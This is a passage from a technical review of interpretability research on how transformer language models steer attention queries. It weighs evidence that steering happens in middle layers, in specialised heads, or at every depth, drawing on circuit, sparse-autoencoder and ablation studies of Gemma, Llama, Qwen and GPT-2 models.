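The researchers plot the size of the change for each head but give no single summary figure. The plots for the best "unknown" feature use a scale of about 0.3 in either direction for Gemma 2 2B, 0.2 for Llama and 0.15 for Gemma 2 9B. This suggests that even the most affected heads lost only part of their possible attention to the name. The push was also fairly strong, so a feature at its ordinary strength may have a smaller effect. In a related experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, which they put at around twice the length of the stream vector. On that basis, an $\alpha$ of 100 is roughly a third to a half of the vector's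 length.

That related experiment does show that the features affect behaviour. Adding the "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse to answer almost every question, while removing its direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. However, the researchers also added the feature at the tokens that end the user's question, so these refusals may not come from reduced attention to the name.

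The best features in the table lie around the middle. The top "unknown" feature is 58 per cent of the way through Gemma 2 2B, 50 per cent through Gemma 2 9B and 47 per cent through Llama, and the heads it affects are in later layers. The writing version of the single-layer claim predicts this arrangement. But the other features in the table range from about a third to nearly four fifths of the way through, too widely spread to form a narrow band.

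A more serious problem with counting this as query steering is that the researchers changed the stream at the name, while the fact-extracting heads compute their queries at the end of the prompt. The change can reach those heads directly only through the key at the name, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that it works through keys. Heads in the layers between could carry some of the change to the end of the prompt and so alter the queries there, but the experiment doesn't separate the two paths. It does show that a middle-layer feature can raise or lower how much later heads attend to a position.

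### What happens at different depths

Some researchers have studied more broadly what each part of the network contributes. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that middle layers turn information about particular words into more abstract information about rules. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and report the same broad pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and two other Qwen3 models.

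One experiment used pairs of sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. A simple classifier learned to recognise the pattern in one set of words from what a single layer adds to the stream, and was then tested on the other set. It did best on the middle layers. At about the same depth, a second classifier was less accurate at identifying the current word. This agrees with the shortage of token-tied features in Gemma's middle layers, and comes from a different method and mostly different models.

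The result matters for query steering because a useful query often has to express an abstract condition. In the fruit example, the query has to express "is a fruit" in a form that matches "Peach", and a copy of the word "fruit" might not match. If such conditions form in the middle layers, those layers are a plausible source of the features that steer queries.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They subtracted what one layer had written from the input of a single later layer, then recomputed only that later layer. Its output changed most when the subtracted contribution came from the middle of the network, and skipping whole layers gave similar results. This experiment comes closer than the classifiers to testing the writing version of the claim. But the subtraction affects the later layer's queries, keys, values and MLP, so the output could change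 a lot even if the heads still attend to the same places.

Their own summary seems to contradict the single-layer view, partly because it uses "route" in a different sense. It says that the outer layers "preserve and route" information while the middle layers transform it. To classify heads, the researchers recorded the size of each head's output at every token generated for ten school mathematics problems. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much of the information that carries over to the next token is available from either head alone, and how much only from the two together. Heads with more of the first kind are common in the outer layers, and heads with more of the second kind are common in the middle. Neither quantity involves queries or the positions that a head attends to. "Routing" here means something like passing on existing information, so the finding is not evidence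 for or against a middle layer that steers queries.

Steering also works only if later heads still read from the context. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, looked for the depth at which reading from the context stops mattering in older models, including Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. They asked "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced the stream vectors at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap was in the lower two thirds of the network, but still answered "Rome" if it was in the top third. By that depth, the end of the prompt had apparently received the information it needed from the country's name.

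The researchers also replaced the stream at all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. On questions about capitals, this did no harm in roughly the top 30 per cent of layers. On simple sums, tested with the mathematics model Llemma-7B, it was harmless only in the top 10 per cent. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral's performance never fully recovered. So there is no fixed layer at which models stop using the context. Still, a feature that enters the stream in the last few layers often has little left to steer, which gives the claim a rough upper limit. The study gives no lower limit, because changes to the context matter from the first layers onwards.

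More recent models show a change in how widely they attend. Ahmad and Yun (2026), in *SpotAttention*, wanted to process long texts with less computation by letting each layer ignore most of the context. They attached a small network to each attention layer of several Qwen3 models and trained it to predict where that layer attends, averaged over its heads. The network always keeps the first and most recent blocks of text, then enough others to cover 90 per cent of the remaining predicted attention.

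On texts of 16,000 tokens, the early and middle layers needed up to 70 to 85 per cent of the context, whereas layers beyond two-thirds depth needed only 5 to 15 per cent. The pattern held on other tests and with other settings. One possible explanation is that the middle layers determine what to look for and the later heads then attend only to that. On this account, the middle layers would specialise in writing and the late layers in reading.

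However, attention can be narrow without being steered, since a head that always attends to the same kind of token has narrow attention whatever its query contains. Averaging over heads can also hide the selective ones. If three heads in a layer select one word and the other 61 attend broadly, the layer will seem to need most of the context. This may well happen in Llama-3.3-70B, because the heads that pick out the fruit are mostly between layers 30 and 55 of 80, before or around two-thirds depth. In the newer Qwen3.5 models, where only eight layers have full attention, Ahmad and Yun found a U-shape, with broad attention again at the end. Where attention narrows therefore depends on the architecture.

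### Why the middle is a plausible place

There is also a functional argument for the middle, which doesn't depend on these measurements. Suppose a layer writes a feature that makes later heads attend to fruit. At least one earlier attention layer must have moved information about the question to the position where the model will answer. Earlier layers must also have represented which listed items are fruits, or the keys will contain nothing for the query to match. A later layer must then have heads that can use the feature, and the model usually needs further layers to turn what those heads copy into an answer. A feature in the first layer fails the first two conditions, and one in the last layer has no later heads to steer. The circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the right name fits this pattern, since the heads that write its steering information are about two thirds of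 the way through the model.

A toy calculation shows how much this argument can support. Assume that a layer's usefulness for steering grows in proportion to the number of layers it can draw on and to the number of layers that can still respond. In a model with $N$ layers, the weight of layer $L$ is then

$$w_L \propto L\,(N-L)$$

which is largest at $L = N/2$. In a 40-layer model, the middle third of the layers would do nearly half of all the steering. But the best five adjacent layers would account for only about 19 per cent of it, and the best single layer for less than 4 per cent. A layer a quarter of the way through would still do three quarters as much as the one in the middle.

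The assumption is crude, and a different one could give a narrower peak. If steering needed ten layers of preparation and ten layers of response, the first ten and last ten layers would do no steering, but nothing would single out one of the twenty layers between them. The argument also applies mainly to steering that depends on a condition earlier layers must compute. A head that looks for an earlier copy of the current word needs much less preparation, so its query could be ready after very few layers.

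A single specialised layer would need further explanation, such as a training pressure that makes it efficient to gather all the steering features in one place. None of the studies here identifies such a pressure. The residual stream seems to reduce any such pressure, because different layers can write steering features at different times without loss.

The evidence on middle layers thus supports only the weakest of the three claims, that they do somewhat more query steering than the rest. Even this claim relies heavily on Liu and Deng's totals, because the best intervention acts mainly on keys and the studies of depth don't isolate queries. None of the evidence points to a single layer. A band of specialised layers remains possible, but the features and changes described here extend over a third of the network or more, much more than the five layers in 40 that the band claim was meant to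 cover.

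## The case for specialised heads in several layers

A layer's total contribution doesn't show whether all of its heads contribute a little or two or three contribute nearly all of it. Researchers who test heads individually usually find that a few heads, spread across more than one layer, make most of the contribution on a given task. Some of their experiments also isolate queries much better than the experiments that support a specialised middle layer.

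### Finding the right name

The best-known example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

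The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A name such as 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8, with both numbers counted from zero. Leaving out some minor parts, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", several early heads attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it. They add to the stream that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
2. At the final "to", four heads attend mainly to the second "John" and copy this information to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). They are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.
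3. Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, compute their queries at "to". Because of the copied information, these queries match the first "John" less well, so the heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the answer.

The inhibition heads affect the name movers by changing their queries. The researchers showed this with path patching, which replaces what one component contributes to another and leaves its other direct effects alone. They ran the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names and saved each head's output. Then they reran the original sentence, feeding one saved output at a time into only the name movers' queries. For four heads, this clearly weakened the model's preference for "Mary". When they replaced all four contributions at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

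Wang and colleagues focused on queries because they thought the key at "Mary" would hold little information about the task. A stronger reason is that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the keys at "Mary" and at the first "John" cannot depend on which name appears again later. If the sentence continues with "Mary gave a drink to" instead, both keys stay the same. Any shift of attention from one of these names to the other must therefore come from the query.

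The inhibition heads carry two kinds of information: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Position matters more, and together the two account for the whole difference in attention between "Mary" and the first "John". This suggests that repeating both names could confuse the model. Normally it prefers the wrong name in 0.7 per cent of sentences. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the rate rose to 23 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the rate slightly, from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent.

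In this circuit, two layers write the steering information and two others read it, which rules out a single routing layer for this task. But the two writing layers are adjacent, at about 58 and 67 per cent of the network's depth, so the circuit would fit fairly well with routing in a narrow band of layers. The difference between heads within those two layers supports the head view, since only four of the 24 had a significant effect on the name movers' queries.

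### A signal one dimension wide

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked at what the inhibition heads actually write. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each head can write into a 64-dimensional part of it. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split the combined value and output matrix of each head into 64 pieces:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

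Each piece reads the stream along one direction $u_i$ and writes along one direction $v_i$, with strength $s_i$. They then measured how well a piece fits a later head, using a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced for whole heads:

$$\mathrm{CS}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of the earlier head, or one piece of it, and $B = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ belongs to the later head. The double bars denote a matrix's overall size. A high score means much of what the earlier head writes lies in directions that the later head uses to compute its attention scores.

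For whole heads, pairs that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Scoring the pieces separately gave much clearer results. One piece of head 8.6 fitted name mover 9.9 far better than the rest of that head did, scoring five standard deviations above the average piece. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern.

The researchers deleted these pieces from the model's weights, one at a time. In most cases this reduced the gap between the name mover's attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" by 7 to 14 per cent, although for head 7.3 it made little difference. They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one direction. A large multiple with one sign made head 9.9 avoid whichever name came first, and the opposite sign made it avoid whichever came second. The direction therefore indicates a position, regardless of the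 names used.

When Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals between nearly identical sentences, the model's average preference for the right name fell by 97.5 per cent, but its answer switched in only 35 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence that the narrow signals matter, though something else evidently helps determine the answer.

The inhibition heads are also active outside sentences about two people. On ordinary web text, they are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating something. The researchers tested this with a task in which the model reads a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. They varied the strength of one piece in each of three inhibition heads. The three strengths define a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it made the name mover attend to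 different items on the list. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up, which may help to explain why the model does poorly on longer lists. Setting the three strengths according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four.

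Later work supports the main finding but not a general rule that one dimension is enough. Using a different measure, Yamagiwa and colleagues found strong links between some of the same heads. Lee and colleagues needed several directions to match a particular word in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Merullo and colleagues note that their score does not apply directly to models with rotary position encodings, because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices. They found narrow channels for queries and values, but not for keys.

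### Heads that select from a list

Sen Sharma and colleagues use the term "filter heads" for the heads in Llama-3.3-70B that find the fruit in a list. Query steering acts on these heads, since their queries carry the condition an item has to meet. To test how much the model relies on them, the researchers blocked them by restricting the last token's attention in these heads to a marker at the start of the text.

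They did this for several tasks, each with its own set of heads, and used only prompts that the model had answered correctly:

| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item that fits | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose its letter in a multiple-choice question | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first item that fits | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
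| Name the last item that fits | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

This is close to what the head view predicts for tasks that select an item. For counting and for checking whether an item is present, the model seems to use other methods. Random heads from the same layers would be the fairest comparison, because heads drawn from the whole network can't show whether the effect comes from particular heads or from the layers they are in.

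The heads specialise in a kind of operation rather than in a particular category such as fruit. When the researchers transplanted queries in the set of heads they had found using objects, the model chose the person with the right profession 84 per cent of the time. The transplant worked 58 per cent of the time for the country of a landmark and 50 per cent for a person's nationality, but only 4 per cent for words that rhyme. Adding the query for "is a fruit" to the query for "is a vehicle" produced a query that selected items of either kind 65 per cent of the time, as one would expect if the condition enters the query as a sum of directions.

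Most of these heads are spread over a middle third of the model's 80 layers. The layers that read the condition therefore span many more than the ten that the band claim would allow in a model of this size. It is harder to tell which layers write the condition. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the whole stream at the last two tokens with the stream from another prompt, one layer at a time. When they did this in roughly the same middle layers, the model picked the item that met the other prompt's condition in up to about 70 per cent of cases. When they did it after layer 60, the model gave the other prompt's answer. So the condition is in the stream while the filter heads are reading it, but earlier layers could have written it.

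### Labelling sentences with invented words

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where the model writes such information. Gao and Gao gave models a short list of sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label such as "foo" or "bar". For example, "foo" might follow every pleasant remark and "bar" every complaint. The prompt ended with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model had to supply the label. It couldn't have learned what the labels meant during training, so it had to compare the new sentence with the examples.

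Gao and Gao studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In each model, middle-layer heads add the class of an example sentence (pleasant or unpleasant, say) to the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the last arrow, later heads compute a query from the class of the new sentence, attend to labels with a matching class and copy them. Qwen has about ninety of these later heads.

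Three experiments separate the roles of value, key and query. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the effect on the answer passed mainly through the values at the label words. When they replaced an example sentence with one from the other class, the effect passed mainly through the keys at the label words. In the third experiment, the query flip, they changed the class of the new sentence and left the examples unchanged.

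The researchers scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. In Qwen, the query flip lowered the margin by 1.33 nats (units of natural logarithm), which divides the odds of the right label against the other by about 3.8. They then reran the original prompt, replacing selected head outputs at the last arrow with those from the flipped prompt. Replacing the outputs of all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 1.10 of the 1.33 nats. Replacing only two, L22h10 and L23h26 (head 10 in layer 22 and head 26 in layer 23), reproduced 0.53 nats, or 40 per cent of the total. Random pairs from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats.

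A head could change the answer without affecting any query, so Gao and Gao repeated the patch while holding later queries at their original values. Fixing the queries in layers 24 to 29 reduced the effect from 0.53 to 0.14 nats, and fixing those in layers 24 to 35 reduced it to 0.04. About 93 per cent of the pair's effect therefore passes through the queries of later heads. None of the evidence for a specialised middle layer isolates query steering this well.

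The direction the two heads write is also almost at right angles (cosine 0.07) to the one that marks the class at the label words, which would have been the simplest signal to use. But 64 per cent of what the pair writes (measured by squared length) lies in the space of directions that the reading heads' queries use for matching, compared with 4 per cent for a random space of the same size. The signal appears to suit the reading heads as a group, though it does not line up with any one of them.

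The random pairs show that most of the 32 heads in each of layers 22 and 23 contribute very little to steering queries. But a depth profile of this experiment would peak around those layers, so anyone who saw only the profile could reasonably conclude that the layers as a whole specialise in steering queries.

### The same task in three models

The other two models use different heads for the same job. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao found no pair of heads that carries 40 per cent of the effect. They later removed heads one at a time at the last arrow and looked at where the important ones attend. Heads that attend mainly to the new sentence probably supply its class to the arrow, so the researchers labelled them query heads. They found seven in SmolLM3, eight in Llama and two more in Qwen.

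| Model | Query heads identified | Their layers | Depth in the network | Main layers of the reading heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 4 | 20–23 | 56–64% | 21–29 |
| SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) | 7 | 17–22 | 47–61% | 21–29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 8 | 11–15 | 39–54% | 14–27 |

Removing Llama's eight query heads together lowered the margin by 0.50 nats when the labels were rare words and by 0.15 when they were symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Removing SmolLM3's seven query heads together with one further head lowered it by 0.68 with rare words and 0.48 with symbols. Removing random sets of heads lowered it by at most 0.12.

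Gao and Gao write that the query-side effect in Llama spans layers 10 to 27. They base this on patches that reproduced 0.03 nats of an effect in layers 0 to 9, 0.18 in layers 10 to 17 and 0.13 in layers 18 to 27. However, they list these figures under the experiment that changes an example sentence, and in their comparison of the models they mark the query test as not run for Llama. The figures may therefore show where heads at the arrow read the examples, rather than where the model writes the class of the new sentence. The eight query heads are better evidence about where it writes the class, although the search that found them covered only part of the network.

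On the writing side, these results give the band claim some support, because the query heads identified so far occupy between four and six layers in each model. However, the band lies at a different depth in each model, and Qwen's begins slightly later than Llama's ends. In Qwen, the only one of the three models with a query flip for particular heads, the two main heads account for less than half of the effect. On the reading side, the heads are spread over a quarter of the network in Qwen and SmolLM3 and half of it in Llama, so no narrow band does the reading.

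Gao and Gao also found a signal that affects whether the model uses the examples at all. A head has to put its attention somewhere, and when nothing useful is available, many heads put it on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. In Qwen, when every label in the prompt is different, the reading heads attend mostly to this token and the model usually gives none of the labels. When a label appears more than once, early heads detect the repeat, and heads in layers 20 to 23 gather this information at the last arrow.

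To test the signal, the researchers added it to prompts without repeated labels. In three strong reading heads, the score of the first token fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to the scores of matching labels. The largest drop multiplies the ratio of attention on a matching label to attention on the first token by about 38. A random direction of the same size changed the scores by at most 0.2. The signal had a much smaller effect on which labels the heads preferred.

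The same reading heads therefore respond to at least two signals in their queries, one about the class of the new sentence and one about repeated labels. Query steering accounts for only part of the repeated-label signal's effect on the answer. When Gao and Gao removed that signal from the queries of twenty reading heads and left it everywhere else, they cancelled only a quarter to a third of the effect.

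Both signals reach the arrow in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-4B, which is again consistent with a middle band. But the repeat signal's place varies even within the Qwen3 family. In the two smaller models, which have 28 layers, it is largest relative to the rest of the stream at layer 22, nearly 80 per cent of the way through.

### Three heads in one layer

Specialised heads can also be concentrated in a single layer. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied how chat models take on a persona, such as a humorous or a sycophantic one. For each of six personas, the researchers took the average difference between a model's activations when it answered under instructions to adopt the persona and when it answered under neutral instructions. This difference gives a direction that represents the persona.

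The persona direction changed gradually through the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It then turned sharply at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and stayed almost the same through the remaining layers. The researchers next added the direction to the output of one attention block or MLP at a time. This made the persona much stronger only at the layer where the direction had turned, except that in Qwen the tendency to make things up responded most strongly at layer 19.

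Within each of these layers, three heads, which Izawa and colleagues call style modulation heads, contributed most of the persona direction. They were largely the same three for every persona. Intervening on just those heads produced the persona and damaged the text's coherence less than intervening on the whole stream.

If all specialised heads clustered like this, the single-layer view and the head view would be nearly the same. But these heads stand out for what they write into the residual stream. A persona direction could affect the wording through later MLPs, the values that later heads copy or the final choice of word, without changing where any head attends. The study therefore supports the view that a model can concentrate a function in one layer, but it does not show that query steering is such a function. The layers are also at very different relative depths, about 70 per cent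 of the way through Qwen and 44 per cent of the way through Llama.

### Is a head the right unit?

An objection to the whole approach is that heads may not be natural units either. Engineers divide a layer into heads when they design a model, and a head need not learn just one job during training.

A head might be too large a unit, because it can do several unrelated things, as the feature-by-feature study described earlier found for most heads in GPT-2 small. In the circuit for names, for example, some of the heads that register the repeated "John" are induction heads, which researchers already knew for a different job, continuing a sequence that has occurred before. Merullo and colleagues' results also suggest a smaller unit, since only one or two of an inhibition head's 64 pieces carry the signal to the name mover. The other pieces could be doing something unrelated.

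A single head might also be too small a unit to study, because several heads can share one computation. Researchers call this attention superposition, since a network can similarly spread a feature over many neurons. For example, one head might attend to fruits and vehicles and copy both, while another attends only to vehicles and cancels the copied vehicles. Together they select fruit, although neither looks like a fruit selector on its own. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads at once to change even one simple completion, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

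Defenders of the head view can accept that most heads have several roles, as long as certain heads matter far more than their neighbours for a particular kind of steering. Gao and Gao tested this fairly directly. Removing twenty of Qwen's reading heads at the arrow lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing any single reading head lowered it by no more than 0.09 nats, so a search for one essential head would have missed the group.

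They also suggest why reading needs so many heads when two can do much of the writing. No head in Qwen changes the margin directly by more than about 0.2 nats. If the heads' direct contributions have to produce a margin of 1.3 nats, the minimum number of heads is

$$\left\lceil \frac{1.3}{0.2} \right\rceil = 7$$

and in practice the model uses many more. The heads that write the class of the new sentence have an easier job, because they only need to produce a signal that later heads can pick up. On this account, the model divides the reading among many heads because each has a weak output, and not because each holds a fragment of the answer. A tiny four-layer model that Gao and Gao trained on a similar task fits the account, because its heads were strong enough for one or two of them to do the reading.

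Their follow-up, however, suggests that weak output is only part of the explanation. The researchers removed seventeen of the twenty reading heads, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with rare-word labels and by 0.50 with symbols. If weak output were the full explanation, amplifying the remaining three heads should have made up for the loss. Multiplying their output by four reduced the losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and stronger amplification made things worse. The missing heads must have contributed information that the other three lacked, as one would expect from attention superposition.

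The groups of heads are fairly stable from one version of a model to another, which supports the case for specialised heads. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 have their five strongest reading heads in the same places. Gao and Gao also tested a set of 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B in the version trained to follow instructions. With only these heads working normally at the arrow, the model kept 79 per cent of the part of its margin that depends on the examples, while with a random set of the same size it kept none.

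But 189 heads are about 16 per cent of the model's 1,152, and they include heads that write the answer or work against the reading heads. The set also depends on the task. Gao and Gao named 79 heads for invented labels. When they used ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, another 110 became important, some of them additional reading heads. These extra heads attend in much the same way when the labels are invented, but barely affect the answer in that case. A list of specialised heads therefore describes how a model handles a certain kind of prompt, and a wider range of tasks would probably add more heads, perhaps in more layers.

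## The case for steering at every depth

If each new kind of task adds heads in further layers to the list, a wide enough range of tasks should reveal some query steering at every depth, as the distributed view predicts. Experiments on single tasks can't easily confirm this, because they show only the layers that matter for their prompts. A better test is to survey all the features in a model, as Liu and Deng did by counting the query specialists in each layer. A query specialist is a feature whose simulated attention falls almost entirely on ten keys in at least one head of the next layer.

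### How many features are specialists?

They found specialists at every depth in all three models. On average, 39.5 per cent of a layer's features qualify in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. That is about 8,800 features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and 3,200 in Llama.

The threshold of 95 per cent is a choice, so Liu and Deng also report the shares for lower ones:

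| Attention that the top ten keys must exceed | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 43.8% | 58.5% | 11.7% |
| 75% | 50.9% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 59.3% | 72.8% | 21.1% |
| 25% | 69.0% | 79.7% | 28.8% |

The order of the models stays the same throughout, and the researchers report that the depth profile also keeps its shape at the loosest threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, two thirds of the features that pass at 25 per cent also pass at 95 per cent, compared with only one third in Llama, so the exact cut-off matters fairly little for Gemma-2-9B.

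It is odd to call a feature a specialist when half of all features qualify. Part of the explanation is that a feature needs to pass in only one head. Liu and Deng note that the average count for a single head is low, even though many features pass in some head or other. Gemma-2-9B has 16 heads per layer. If a share $p$ of features passed in each head, and passing in one head were independent of passing in another, then

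$$1-(1-p)^{16} = 0.538$$

which gives a $p$ of about 4.7 per cent. So perhaps one feature in twenty can focus a given head. The same calculation for Gemma-2-2B, which has eight heads per layer, gives about 6 per cent. The larger model's higher share may therefore just reflect its greater number of heads.

The softmax also makes the threshold easier to pass than it looks, because it turns moderate differences in score into very large differences in attention. If a feature's scores with the 16,384 keys were drawn at random from a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 7 would be enough, more often than not, for the top ten keys to hold over 95 per cent of the attention. A feature can therefore qualify because a head produces large scores, even if the feature isn't tuned to any meaningful set of keys. A "specialist" is probably best understood as a feature that could steer at least one head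 strongly, not necessarily one whose function is to steer.

Llama's much lower share is harder to explain. Liu and Deng point out that its SAE dictionary is twice as large, which would lower the percentage even if the number of specialists were the same, but Llama also has fewer than half as many specialists per layer. The larger dictionary also contains more competing keys, but doubling them raises the lead that the top ten need by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, from 10.3 in Gemma.

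They also suggest that the larger dictionary splits one feature into several weaker ones, each with a fraction of the original score. However, their derivation leaves out the normalisation step, which rescales a short vector to a standard length. Splitting would therefore lower the scores only if the parts pointed in different directions, since parts that shared a direction would each get the full score. Llama also has 32 heads per layer, which gives every feature more chances to qualify. The gap between the models could be real, or it could come from how two research groups trained their SAEs. Either way, the counts support the distributed view much better in Gemma than in Llama.

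### Removing specialists layer by layer

The counts describe what features could do to attention. Liu and Deng tested their actual effect by removing specialists from running models and comparing each one with a control feature from the same layer. The table gives the median change in the attention row, measured as KL divergence.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Specialist removed | Control removed | Pairs in which the specialist had the larger effect |
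|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 12% | 0.246 | 0.00008 | 100% |
| | 10 | 24% | 0.056 | 0.00006 | 98% |
| | 15 | 36% | 0.056 | 0.00009 | 100% |
| | 20 | 48% | 0.040 | 0.00029 | 99% |
| | 25 | 60% | 0.034 | 0.00014 | 100% |
| | 30 | 71% | 0.024 | 0.00006 | 100% |
| | 35 | 83% | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 100% |
| | 40 | 95% | 0.028 | 0.00005 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 31% | 0.181 | 0.00168 | 99% |
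| | 14 | 44% | 0.012 | 0.00017 | 100% |
| | 16 | 50% | 0.045 | 0.00058 | 97% |
| | 18 | 56% | 0.045 | 0.00054 | 97% |
| | 20 | 63% | 0.059 | 0.00066 | 97% |
| | 22 | 69% | 0.034 | 0.00048 | 97% |
| | 24 | 75% | 0.012 | 0.00025 | 97% |
| | 26 | 81% | 0.016 | 0.00052 | 99% |
| | 28 | 88% | 0.030 | 0.00052 | 93% |
| | 30 | 94% | 0.012 | 0.00023 | 98% |

For a head that compares two words, a divergence of 0.246 corresponds to a shift in attention from roughly 83/17 to an even split. A divergence of 0.040 corresponds to a shift from 64/36 to an even split, and 0.010 to a shift from 57/43. So the typical effect is large at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, moderate at layer 20 and small at layer 35.

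This is the best evidence for the distributed view. At every depth tested, removing a specialist almost always moved attention more than removing its control did. The effect was largest at the shallowest layer tested in each model. The equivalent experiment on key hubs showed no peak in the middle layers. The largest median drop in attention came at layer 10 in Gemma and layer 26 in Llama.

Two details offer weak support for a middle band. In Llama, the effect is higher from layer 16 to layer 22 than at layer 14 or 24, but at layer 10 it is three times as high as at any of these layers. In Gemma, removing a control feature moved attention most at layer 20, almost exactly halfway through the model. The controls are closer to ordinary features than the specialists are, so features in general might have more influence on attention in the middle layers. But the effects are tiny, and the controls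 in Llama show no such pattern.

The experiment reports the typical effect of a specialist, but a layer's total steering also depends on how many specialists it has and how often they are active. These figures therefore don't show that layer 5 does the most steering. Suppose one layer has 2,000 specialists, each active on one token in 10,000 with an effect of 0.2, and another has 8,000, each active on one token in 1,000 with an effect of 0.05. If we simply add up the effects, the first layer averages 0.04 per token and the second 0.4. The second layer does ten times as much steering, even though its effect in a table like this one would be four times smaller.

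The test conditions may also favour early layers. Few earlier layers have added to the residual stream at that point, so a single feature at its peak can make up much of the next head's input. And because the test covers only each feature's strongest head, a feature that shifts ten heads slightly will seem weaker than one that shifts a single head a lot.

### Two kinds of layer in Gemma

In both Gemma-2 models, the number of specialists rises and falls with a period of two layers. Liu and Deng connect this with Gemma-2's design, which alternates between layers where a position can attend only to a window of recent tokens and layers where it can attend to all of the preceding text. Llama-3.1-8B uses full attention in every layer, and its counts do not oscillate.

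The counts come from the weights alone, without text or positions, so the window can't affect them directly. Training must have produced different query and key matrices in the two kinds of layer, or different features going into them. It is hard to think of another reason for a period of exactly two layers, though the evidence covers only three models from two families, and the families differ in other ways too. One could test this explanation on a model with full attention in every sixth layer, which should show a period of six.

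The oscillation shows that layers can differ in how features steer their heads, and that a designer's choice can cause the difference. But Gemma has both kinds of layer throughout its depth, so this specialisation isn't confined to the middle. It also makes claims about any particular layer harder to support. If layer 21 has more specialists in front of it than layers 20 and 22, that may only be because it is the other kind of layer, and the fair comparison is with layers 19 and 23.

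The table of interventions has the same problem, because its Gemma layers are five apart and so alternate between the two kinds. Layers 5, 15, 25 and 35 have effects of 0.246, 0.056, 0.034 and 0.010. Layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 have effects of 0.056, 0.040, 0.024 and 0.028. Neither series peaks in the middle, so the alternation doesn't mask a middle peak in these data.

### How later layers read a feature

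Liu and Deng consider only the next layer's heads, so their counts may miss more steering at some depths than at others. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies how features affect all later layers. In that paper, "query" means a feature that a whole later layer reads, including its MLP, so the results are not specifically about attention queries.

Their method predicts which output tokens a feature promotes. It can count only the feature's direct effect on the output, or also include the changes that the feature causes in later layers. To check the predictions, the researchers strengthened each feature in a running model and noted the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. In Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, they compared the two versions on 100 features at each of four depths:

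| Layer | Tokens predicted from the direct effect alone | Tokens predicted with later layers included |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 15.6% |

Including later layers improves the predictions most for early features. It doesn't help for features near the end of the network, where the researchers think it mainly adds noise. So features a quarter of the way through the network seem to work largely by changing what later layers do. That fits steering from early layers. However, the predictions are poor at both early depths, and some or all of the effect could pass through MLPs.

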